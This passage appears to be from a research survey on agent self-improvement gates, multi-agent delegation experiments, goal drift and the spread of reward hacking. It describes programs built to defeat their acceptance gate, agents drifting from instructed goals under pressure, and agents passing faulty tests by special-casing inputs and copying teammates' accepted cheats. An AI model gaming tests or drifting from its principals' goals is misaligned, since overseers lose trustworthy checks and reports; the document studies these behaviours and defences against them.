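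Tadepalli used METR's time horizons to measure capability and estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. This gave returns on capability of 3.45. The returns on efficiency were 1.07, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

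Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much AI research speeds up when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents arrived, but this figure appears to be rising. Two of the researchers added in a note for METR (2026) that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration".

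The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and the side can depend on the assumptions about computing power. They also provide little evidence about how much an agent can improve by rewriting its harness while the model stays fixed.

### What a gate has to achieve

These growth models assume that A measures real ability. In an agent loop, the gate's mistakes can turn apparent progress into decline.

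Suppose a share q of proposals are improvements, each of which would raise the true score by G points, and the rest would each lower it by L points. The gate accepts a share s of the improvements and a share f of the harmful changes. The expected change in the true score per round is then

q·s·G − (1 − q)·f·L

For example, a gate might accept 90% of improvements and 10% of harmful changes, with G and L both equal to 5 points. If one proposal in five is an improvement, the average round gains 0.2 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.9 points and loses 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 points. The true score rises by 0.5 points per round, or 50 points over 100 rounds. Without a gate, it would fall by 3 points per round.

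Now suppose the agents have found most of the easy improvements, so that only one proposal in twenty is good. The average round gains 0.05 × 0.9 × 5 = 0.225 points and loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.475, so the true score falls by 0.25 points per round. About two-thirds of the changes that pass the gate are now harmful, though the gate is as accurate as before. With these numbers, the true score falls whenever fewer than one proposal in ten is an improvement. A loop may therefore get worse instead of levelling off when good proposals become rare. Its measured score will still rise if the gate accepts only changes that raise that score.

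Suppose a fraction q of proposed changes are good, and the gate accepts good changes with probability s and bad ones with probability f. If accepted good changes raise the true score by G on average and accepted bad ones lower it by L, the true score rises only if f/s is smaller than qG/((1 − q)L). When G and L are equal and good changes are rare, f/s must be below roughly q. For example, if one proposal in a thousand is an improvement, the gate must be about a thousand times as likely to accept a good change as a bad one. If L is ten times as large as G, the gate must be about ten thousand times as likely to do so.

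If a change must pass two independent checks of the same quality, s falls to 81% and f to 1%, and the loop that was declining instead gains about 0.16 points per round. But if both checks make the same mistakes, f stays at 10% and the loop keeps declining.

Compounding would raise q or G as the agent improves. But a more capable agent may also produce harmful changes that are harder to detect, which raises f. If an accepted mistake misleads the agents in later rounds, q falls. The formula alone does not determine which effect is larger, so the values for real gates have to come from experiments.

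### A program that defeats its gate

A perfect gate would accept every improvement and no harmful change, so s would be 1 and f would be 0. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate can do this for all possible programs. They treat an agent as a program, and a gate as another program that compares the current agent with a proposed replacement and always finishes with a yes or a no.

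In the simplest version of the proof, a program's true score is 1 if it prints 1, and 0 if it prints anything else or never stops. The current agent prints 0. The proposed replacement runs the gate on itself, then prints 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.

The gate is wrong whether it accepts this program or rejects it, because a program it accepts is no better than the current agent and one it rejects is an improvement. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result in computability theory, guarantees that a program that runs a test on its own code exists. The proof also works for other true scores, as long as the score depends only on what a program does and some programs score higher than others.

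Moser and colleagues show that no program can reliably search a list of proposals and return any one improvement, a task that might be easier than judging every item. This is also impossible if the program can read the code that generates the list. They build a list in which the first proposal prints 0 if the search selects it and 1 if it doesn't, and every other proposal is a copy of the current agent. If the search selects the first proposal, that proposal is not an improvement, and if it selects anything else, or nothing, it misses the only improvement on the list.

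Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time on every possible proposal. An ordinary program could try every possible sequence of coin flips and give whichever answer comes up more often. That program would be a perfect gate that uses no randomness, and the first theorem rules out such a gate.

Keeping the gate's code secret makes it harder for an agent to construct a proposal that defeats the gate, but such a proposal still exists. The protection may also weaken over time, because every acceptance or rejection gives the agent more evidence about how the gate works. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person, since a person's judgement is not a program of this kind, so they don't establish how good that judgement is.

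### Bounded tests and drift

A gate can make perfect decisions once everything has a limit. Moser and colleagues set fixed limits on the number of steps each program can take to produce its answer, the number of proposals considered, and the time the agent has to generate each proposal. The gate can then run every candidate and compare the results. The self-referring program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself. That takes longer than any one candidate is allowed to run, so the program times out and scores 0.

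But these decisions are perfect only for the measured score, which ignores anything after the time limit. Moser and colleagues use a simple example to show how much can go wrong. Suppose an agent has ten tasks, and the user wants correct answers however long they take. The gate counts only answers that arrive within its limit. At first the agent gets all ten tasks right, but always too late. In each round it becomes fast on one task and starts to fail another, while the rest stay slow but correct.

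| Round | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

All five changes meet the gate's standard, so it accepts them. The measured score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. This can happen without an agent that tries to deceive the gate or a program that refers to itself. The drift comes entirely from the difference between what the user values and what the gate measures. If the user had no use for late answers, the two scores would be the same and the agent would have improved.

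Moser and colleagues suggest using a short time limit in most rounds and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. This works only if someone also keeps the earlier versions or their results. In round five, the agent scores 5 on both the short and the longer test, so the measured score looks accurate. The loss shows up only when the original agent is also given the longer test, on which it scores 10.

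These results show what can happen, but not how often it does. Every gate misjudges at least one possible proposal, but ordinary agents might never produce it. The gate could still correctly judge 99.9% of the changes that a coding agent actually suggests. Real loops also have time limits and finite budgets, so they fall under the bounded case, where the impossibility proofs don't apply. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems don't rule out self-improvement or useful gates.

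The drift construction is also a hand-built sequence, so it doesn't show how likely agents are to follow it. But agents in a loop don't propose changes at random. If they learn from the gate's decisions, they may become more likely to find its blind spots. Moser and colleagues say it is an open question how fast the true score can fall when agents adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

### Accepting only proved improvements

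A gate can avoid all harmful changes if it is allowed to miss good ones, in the extreme case by rejecting everything. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed a more useful design, in which a program rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile.

The program starts with a set of axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the known properties of its environment, and a utility function, a formula for what counts as success. One part of the program works on its current task while another searches for a new piece of code together with a proof. The proof must show that switching to the new code now would bring higher expected utility than keeping the old code. When the search finds code with such a proof, the program switches to it. The new code may even replace the part that searches for proofs.

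The proof has to show that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code, which would continue searching and might find something better later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

In the gate formula, f is 0 as long as the axioms are true, so the expected change per round is never negative. But s is low. Gödel's incompleteness theorem says that any consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved, so the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove. Moser and colleagues show that any gate of this type misses infinitely many improvements. A machine with limited time must also skip improvements whose proofs would take too long to find, so it could go indefinitely without improving even while good changes were available.

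A proof also doesn't protect the user from a badly specified goal. If the shop owner's rule about refunds were missing from the utility function, the machine could prove that removing the refund step was an improvement. Writing a complete utility function and accurate axioms for an ordinary office task would be very hard. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system based on language models, uses benchmark tests instead of proofs.

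### Faster search or wider reach

When an agent solves more tasks after an update, it may have become better at finding solutions that were always available to it, or the update may have made new solutions possible. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, separates these two effects in an experiment small enough to count every possible solution.

The task was to repair tiny programs with eight true-or-false inputs and seven operators, arranged as a tree. Each operator could be AND, OR or XOR (true if exactly one of its two inputs is true). A repair counted as correct if the program gave the required output for every combination of inputs. The repair agent was a simple search procedure, not a language model. When allowed to change all seven operators, it could produce 3⁷ = 2,187 different programs.

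Lu compared a blind search, which submitted one candidate after another to the checker, with a guided search. After each failure, the guided search received an input on which the candidate had failed, and it skipped every later candidate that would fail on the same input. The blind search needed an average of 1,094 attempts, and the guided search needed 10.42. Guidance reduced attempts about a hundredfold but solved no additional tasks, since both searches could eventually solve the same 2,187. The counts also exclude the work of filtering candidates before submission, so total computation fell by less.

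Widening the agent's permissions had the opposite effect. When the agent could change only the four operators next to the inputs, it could produce just 3⁴ = 81 results. Permission to change the other three raised this to 2,187, but the guided version then needed an average of 10.42 attempts instead of 5.56. An agent limited to a small, fixed number of attempts could therefore solve a smaller share of its tasks with wider permissions.

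One of the new tasks was to output "true" whenever the first four inputs were all true or the last four were all true. Under the old permissions, the final operator was always AND, so the program could output "true" only if both halves did. The left half would therefore have to output "true" even when its inputs were all false, because the right half's inputs might all be true, and vice versa. But then the program would wrongly output "true" when all eight inputs were false, so no search could have solved this task under the old permissions.

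Extra votes from a judge don't expand what an agent can achieve either. If the judge is right at least two-thirds of the time on each answer, independent votes make its verdicts more reliable, but they don't change which answers it should accept.

Gains from better search can compound for a while, but they level off once the agent has found everything its tools and permissions allow. Wider permissions raise that limit, though they may also let agents make harmful changes that were impossible before. Researchers cannot tell from a higher benchmark score whether an update improved the agent's search or expanded what it can reach. To show that its reach has grown, they need at least one solved task that the old version could not have solved with any amount of search.

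## Experiments on delegation

Researchers measure the effect of delegation by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team that runs on the same model. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study kept the instructions, tools and total computing budget the same and varied only the structure of the team.

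In the simplest team, three agents attempt the task independently, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, a planner gives work to three workers and checks what they return, for up to five rounds. A decentralised team has no planner, and its three agents debate one another's answers for three rounds. A hybrid team has a planner, but its workers can also exchange messages. The table shows average success rates for a single agent and two of the teams.

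| Task (benchmark) | Single agent | Independent agents | Planner and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

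Averaged across all six benchmarks, the four teams did only 0.3% worse than a single agent. But a planner with workers did 81% better on financial analysis, and independent agents did 70% worse at crafting.

Kim and colleagues looked for the reason in the agents' logs. In the financial tasks, one worker could research regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. The crafting tasks had little work to divide. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns: it looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. In a team, a planner assigned looking up the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting the wall to three different workers, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Teams with a planner averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. Because the budget was fixed,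 every message between agents left less of it for the task.

A single agent's success rate best predicted whether a team would help. Once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents rarely improved the result. This rule held for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but each combination had only 20 tasks per team, so a single success rate could be off by about 20 percentage points in either direction. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues call the threshold a practical selection rule, not a universal principle. The command-line tasks also show that a team may not help even when the single agent scores low.

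Three newer models fitted the same pattern on web research. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%. These gains are somewhat inflated because they compare a single agent with the best of four teams. The researchers' formula for choosing a team had picked the best structure in 87% of held-out cases with the original models, but for all three newer models it picked the hybrid team, which was never the best.

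### What "17 times the errors" means

Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures cannot be multiples of the number of wrong answers, because a single agent failed 53% of the tasks on average and no team could have failed 17 times as many.

The paper defines two measures. The task-level factor is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

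(1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of a team's failure rate to a single agent's at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates in the paper were 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for independent agents and 46.3% for a planner with workers. On these averages, independent agents failed about 18% more often than a single agent (0.630/0.534 = 1.18), and a planner with workers failed about equally often (0.537/0.534 = 1.01).

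The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors, which use the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause. The factor was 7.8 for the decentralised team and 5.1 for the hybrid. The value of 17.2 for independent agents is hard to reconcile with this definition, because those agents never coordinate and the same paper records no coordination failures for them. Each structure also has only one value for all six benchmarks. After the researchers accounted for other properties of the teams, the factor had no significant effect on success (p = 0.658), although it appeared to matter more where single agents did well. The factor is a poor proxy for ε, the chance that a single handoff loses the user's intent.

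The paper's breakdown of errors is more informative about handoffs. In a context omission, an agent ignores established information that it needs for the next step. Independent agents had a context omission rate of 24.1% and centralised teams 8.3%, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. A planner that compares its workers' results can therefore restore some missing information as well as lose it. But more communication isn't always better, as coordination failures such as misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from 1.8% in centralised teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

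### Questions that change on the way down

*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters that a planner can check only the information it receives. The agents had to find lists of simple facts, such as the publication years of five books or the economic growth rates of four countries. In one version, a single agent searched the web for all the facts. In the delegating version, the planner had no search tool, so it sent questions to sub-agents that ran on the same model and returned only their final answers. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B.

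Requiring parent agents to delegate did not improve overall accuracy, even on items that don't depend on one another, which should be ideal for delegation. When the facts were older than the models' training data, single agents and parents that had to delegate both got 77% right. On newer facts, the single agents got 75% right and the delegating parents 66%. Across 32 combinations of model, subject and period, compulsory delegation did worse than a single agent in 21 and better in 10. Letting the parent choose whether to delegate did not help, partly because the parent answered 21% of the items from memory.

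A shortage of searches cannot explain the gap, because for five books the single agent could make up to ten searches, while the parent could call up to ten sub-agents with two searches each. But lists of at most five items rarely fill a context window, so the experiment barely tested delegation's main advantage.

Some errors began in the brief that the parent agent wrote for its sub-agent. Asked when the 2026 novel *The Night We Met* came out, GPT-5 told its sub-agent to find the release year of a song with that title. The sub-agent correctly gave the song's release year, 2015, which was wrong for the book. Parent agents often added details like this, and the details were usually right for older books. For books newer than its training data, GPT-5 named the correct type of work in only 4% to 6% of the cases where it added one. A single agent can make the same wrong guess, but it also sees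 the search results that contradict that guess.

Other errors arose when sub-agents did not report blocked websites. A single agent saw when a website refused access and could try elsewhere, while a parent learned of it only if the sub-agent mentioned it. Single agents still got 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under compulsory delegation. The blocked items may not have been equally hard in both groups, so Stojanovska and colleagues also tested a remedy by telling sub-agents to report every page they could not open. On recent growth rates, this raised GPT-5's accuracy under compulsory delegation from 35% to 44%, still far below a single agent's 89%. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 73% to 64%.

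Agents also repeated themselves. When a single agent did the work, 7% of pairs of consecutive searches for the same item were the same search in slightly different words, compared with 11% under delegation. Most of the increase came from GPT-5, whose rate rose from 8% to 19%. Telling agents not to repeat searches barely changed this. After receiving a correct answer, parent agents sent out the same question again in 6.4% of cases for older facts and 8.8% for newer ones. In a loop with no fixed end, such repeats would use up the budget without adding anything.

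The exceptions fit Kim and colleagues' threshold fairly well. Working alone, Qwen3-30B scored below 45% on both sets of growth rates and on the ages of recent Nobel laureates, and compulsory delegation raised all three scores by 4 to 11 points. But delegation also raised Claude's score on older product launches from 73% to 89%, which the threshold does not explain.

### Sub-agents that inherit too much

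A parent agent could avoid some of these losses by passing on its whole conversation, as a fork in Claude Code does. But the conversation may contain conclusions that the parent has since corrected. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested whether sub-agents act on these conclusions.

In one example, a list of expenses shows $40 and $30 for groceries, then $50, $25 and $40 for dining. The sub-agent must name the larger category, which is dining. A correct note gives that answer, while an outdated note, written before the later dining expenses came in, gives groceries. The sub-agent always has the full list and could ignore either note. The table shows the accuracy of five sizes of the open model Qwen3 on tasks of this type, which required adding or counting. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

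| Model | List only | List and correct note | List, correct note and 32 copies of the outdated note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | 100% |

Only the 1.7B model did significantly worse when given everything than when given the list alone. The smallest model also followed the outdated notes, but the correct note helped it as much as the outdated ones hurt it. Hu and Ramachandran call the vulnerable range of model sizes a "danger band". The range depends on the task, since an 8B Llama model also did worse when the sums were hard enough.

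Thirty-two copies of one wrong note may seem artificial, and a single copy still left the 1.7B model better off than having no notes. The researchers therefore ran a version in which a parent agent worked through the first expenses, wrote down a conclusion, saw the rest and wrote a correction. A sub-agent inherited the parent's own notes. This time, one copy of the outdated note harmed the 1.7B model, while the 4B and 8B models showed no significant harm.

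The larger models' resistance depended on having the correct note. When Hu and Ramachandran removed it and left only the list and the outdated notes, the 8B model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6% and the 4B model's from 85% to 10%. Both could usually work out the answer from the list, but they followed the outdated notes instead. A sub-agent could face the same problem if its parent corrects a conclusion only after sending the brief.

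Passing on only the correct note worked best, including on two sets of ordinary multi-step questions, where it beat full inheritance by 10 and 7 percentage points. But the researchers knew which note was correct, and a parent agent choosing what to pass on may not. The models tested were also too small to show how often the models behind commercial agents would make the same mistake.

### Fifty rewrites

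These experiments follow information through only one or two handoffs. To study longer chains, researchers borrowed a method that the psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932, in which each participant retells what the previous one passed on. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač et al., 2024) replaced the people with copies of a language model and ran each chain for 50 rewrites. It used 20 starting texts and six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3. Each copy saw only the previous text and an instruction to either rephrase it without changing the meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it.

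Perez and colleagues measured each text's length, reading difficulty, positivity and toxicity, then fitted a straight line that predicted the final value from the initial one. Suppose the length after 50 rewrites is 800 characters plus 0.2 times the initial length. A text of 3,000 characters shrinks to 1,400 after 50 rewrites and, if the pattern continues, to 1,080 after 100. A text of 500 characters grows to 900 and then to 980. Both approach 800/(1 − 0.2) = 1,000 characters, which the researchers call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. At a strength of 1, the starting text would not affect the final value.

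Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter and GPT-4o mini longer. Attraction was weakest when the instruction was to rephrase the text and strongest when it was to continue it, so narrow instructions slowed the drift. The result resembles the convergence to a model's prior that theory predicts, but the four measures do not show whether a particular fact or rule survived.

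Testing only one handoff can lead someone to choose the wrong model for a long chain. When the instruction was to take inspiration, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after the first rewrite, but Llama3-8B's were much less toxic after nine.

### Gains from recursion

Delegation can help more when one agent cannot read all the material. Lumer and colleagues tested their recursive harness on Oolong-Synthetic, a benchmark of questions about whole collections of entries, with documents of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. One document has 1,772 entries in 536,000 tokens. An ordinary coding agent tends to write a script that searches for patterns, which misses entries that need interpretation. In the recursive harness, the parent's script starts sub-agents that read the entries, one at a time or in groups, and then combines their answers.

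Using GPT-5, the recursive harness scored 81.36% on 199 questions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had scored 71.75% with the same model. A simpler form of recursion, in which the copies had no tools, had scored 64.38%, and GPT-5 had scored 59.22% when given the entire document. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the recursive harness scored 89.77%.

Lumer and colleagues credit the harness with the gain of almost ten points (95% interval: 4.2 to 14.8). That interval is too narrow, because they took the Codex score from an earlier paper and treated it as exact. The two harnesses differ in more than recursion, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegating. The researchers also didn't measure what the extra agents cost, which matters because a single agent with the same budget might have improved too.

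It is also unclear whether the gain came from long documents, where delegation should help most. With GPT-5, the recursive harness scored 100% on documents of 1,000 tokens, but 57% at 262,000, 53% at 1 million and 67% at 4 million. Lumer and colleagues write that it beat Codex at 4 million tokens, but 67% is below Codex's average of 71.75% across all lengths. Codex may have scored lower than its average on the longest documents, so only separate Codex scores for each length could show where the gain came from.

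The agents in all these comparisons ran on models that the researchers had not trained to delegate for the experiment. Gandhi and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a reward. Every agent in the tree receives

own success + λ × (share of its direct sub-agents that succeeded)

where λ sets how much good delegation counts. With λ = 0.4, an agent that completes its task while half of its sub-agents succeed earns 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. Because the formula uses the share and not the number of successes, an agent cannot raise its reward just by starting more sub-agents. Each agent also gets credit for its own piece of the work, so a good sub-agent can earn a reward even when the whole task fails.

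One of their tests was a crafting game based on Minecraft, in which making one item may require making several others first. They trained a model with 4 billion weights on items whose recipes were four to six levels deep, then tested it on recipes of seven to nine levels. They set λ to zero because the untrained model already delegated sometimes. The trained agents solved much harder tasks than in training, with trees up to ten levels deep, and some tasks that did not fit into one context window. When sub-tasks could run at the same time, the trained agents finished up to 2.5 times as fast as agents that could not delegate. Training was also more efficient than for a single agent, perhaps because the model could learn from the sub-tasks, which were easier.

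Kim and colleagues' teams did worst at crafting. This is compatible with Gandhi and colleagues' result because the tasks and the agents differed. Crafting a wall in three turns leaves nothing worth delegating, whereas an item with nine levels of ingredients involves many smaller crafting tasks. Gandhi and colleagues' agents could also decide when to delegate and had practised it, while Kim and colleagues imposed the team's structure. An experiment that gave trained and untrained agents the same recipes, with and without a fixed team, would show which difference matters most.

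### Short runs with known answers

Ten levels of delegation is unusually deep for these experiments. Kim and colleagues' teams and the parent agents in *Lost in Delegation* used only one level of sub-agents, and Lumer and colleagues allowed three by default. The deep trees also came from a game where a program could check every sub-task exactly. When Gandhi and colleagues moved to long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons sessions, they had no such program, so they used another language model to judge the sub-agents' work during training.

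The runs were also short. Kim and colleagues' planner had at most five rounds, and agents in these comparisons started each test task without notes from the previous one, so neither improvements nor errors could build up from task to task. The chains of 50 rewrites were longer but had no goal to make progress towards.

Apart from those chains, the researchers also had correct answers or a program that could check success, so they could count the song's release year as an error. The parent agent that had asked for the song had no reason to doubt it.

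## Experiments on the spread of goals and cheating

The experiments on delegation mainly counted failed tasks and wrong answers. Other experiments tested how well a single agent keeps its goal over a long run, and whether departures from a goal or rule spread to later agents.

### A fund manager under pressure

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions were either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. It could not do both, because the fast-growing stocks belonged to companies with high emissions. In each simulated quarter, the agent read the news, looked up emissions, and bought and sold stocks.

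The researchers then put pressure on the agent. If its goal was to cut emissions, a pension fund might write that the environmental policy was costing retirees money, or an article might praise a competitor that had dropped such a policy. Colleagues sent unrelated technical questions as a distraction. Once the agent bought the wrong stocks, more articles praised the change. None of these messages told the agent to change its goal.

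The main drift score compares the agent with a baseline run that has no pressure. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its available money into stocks that fit the goal and the agent under pressure puts in 60%, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score measures inaction, meaning stocks the agent should have sold but kept.

Over 30 quarters, all four models drifted when the instructions only stated the goal. The scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told the agent to spend its whole budget on it.

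That wording was not enough when the goal had two phases. The agent had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents drifted in the second. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of zero in all 240 runs, including some with a first phase of 64 quarters and more than 80,000 tokens, but it kept a few old stocks in the hardest version. In general, agents were worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

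One possible cause of drift is that the instructions get further back in the context window. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most drift scores were much lower, so distance alone explains little. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced everything the agent had done with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of these nonsense replies in the history. This suggests pattern-matching, in which a model continues whatever its earlier replies look like, and does so more strongly as examples accumulate. Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations with the original drift were not statistically significant. The score also counts an agent that copies nonsense as drifting, although it has stopped acting rather than adopted a rival goal.

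In a more telling test, reported in the appendix, the researchers emptied the agent's context window at the end of the first phase but left its instructions and portfolio in place. Drift no longer rose with the length of the first phase. They ran this test to rule out the possibility that large portfolios confuse agents, but it also tested a fresh start, which worked. It was an easy case, though, because the agent faced no pressure afterwards.

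### Taking over from a weaker agent

Newer models drift far less under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, testing the last two with and without reasoning. When the goal was profit and the pressure lasted 30 quarters, all of these models showed zero or near-zero drift, and only the older GPT-4o mini drifted.

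The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. The new model received the original instructions, the whole conversation and the portfolio, and continued for ten quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini without reasoning, which had both resisted the pressure on their own, now moved further from the goal. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to get back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, GPT-4o mini had first pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift.

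Much of the remaining drift in that version came from failing to undo earlier decisions. The models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they had inherited. Similarly, a new agent in a loop could write sound code and still leave its predecessor's bad code in place. Such an agent inherits the state of the work as well as the conversation, and this experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

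A model's own history can have a similar effect. When Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 quarters, Qwen3-235B and Claude without reasoning consistently failed to switch to the new goal. Claude with reasoning usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

How much drift a model inherits depends heavily on the setting, and also on how the instructions are worded. In a simulated emergency room, the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, but they were under pressure to treat the most seriously ill first. Only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over under that pressure. In the stock simulation, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions said that the budget included stocks the fund already held. All the takeovers under pressure continued from a single run of GPT-4o mini, and the models date from 2024 and 2025,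 so the results show that models can inherit drift, but not how often they do in general.

### Learning to cheat from a teammate

Cheating can also persist within a single agent's history. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row, with memory kept between games and the solution hidden where they could find it. Two models never used the solution. The other three often needed several games to discover it, but a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again.

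*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines whether agents pick up reward hacking from other agents. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. Most of them ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test. For example, the program might have to add two numbers while the test expects 2 + 2 to be 5, so every correct program fails. Agents had instructions not to write special code for the test inputs, and to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test anyway, for example by making the program return 5 whenever both inputs were 2.

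When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 and 16 whose members could read a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from an extra sentence in the team instructions, not from being in a team. The sentence said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave it to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

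In later rounds, 94% of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. This gap may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat, because some problems probably make cheating more likely, so teams working on them would both see more cheats and commit more. A later experiment avoided this by controlling what the record contained. The cheating rate without an accepted cheat in the record varied widely between set-ups, but adding a single one raised it sharply. With one cheat in the record, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time instead of 44%, gpt-4.1 86% instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%.

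One commercial model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not copy the cheating at all. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

### Rejections, audits and warnings

An accepted cheat could influence other agents by showing them a method that works or by suggesting that cheating is allowed. Vaid found signs of both. Agents copied the same code far more often when the record listed it as accepted rather than rejected, and some wrote that past records suggested the approach was acceptable. But when he removed the labels and left the sentence about acceptance, 74 of 84 agents still copied the cheat, compared with 81 of 84 with the labels.

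Catching a cheat did not stop later agents from cheating. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the workers who then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. The rejected code had stayed in the record, where the next agent could read it.

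Agents keep notes on failed ideas. If a failed idea was a cheat, later agents may learn how to do it from the note. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents worked well if they came early enough. When the record had no labels, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. With one cheater in a record of six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning. A warning note placed in the record above an honest agent's code made almost no difference.

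### Networks of 256 agents

To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem over several rounds and saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for agents with none. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

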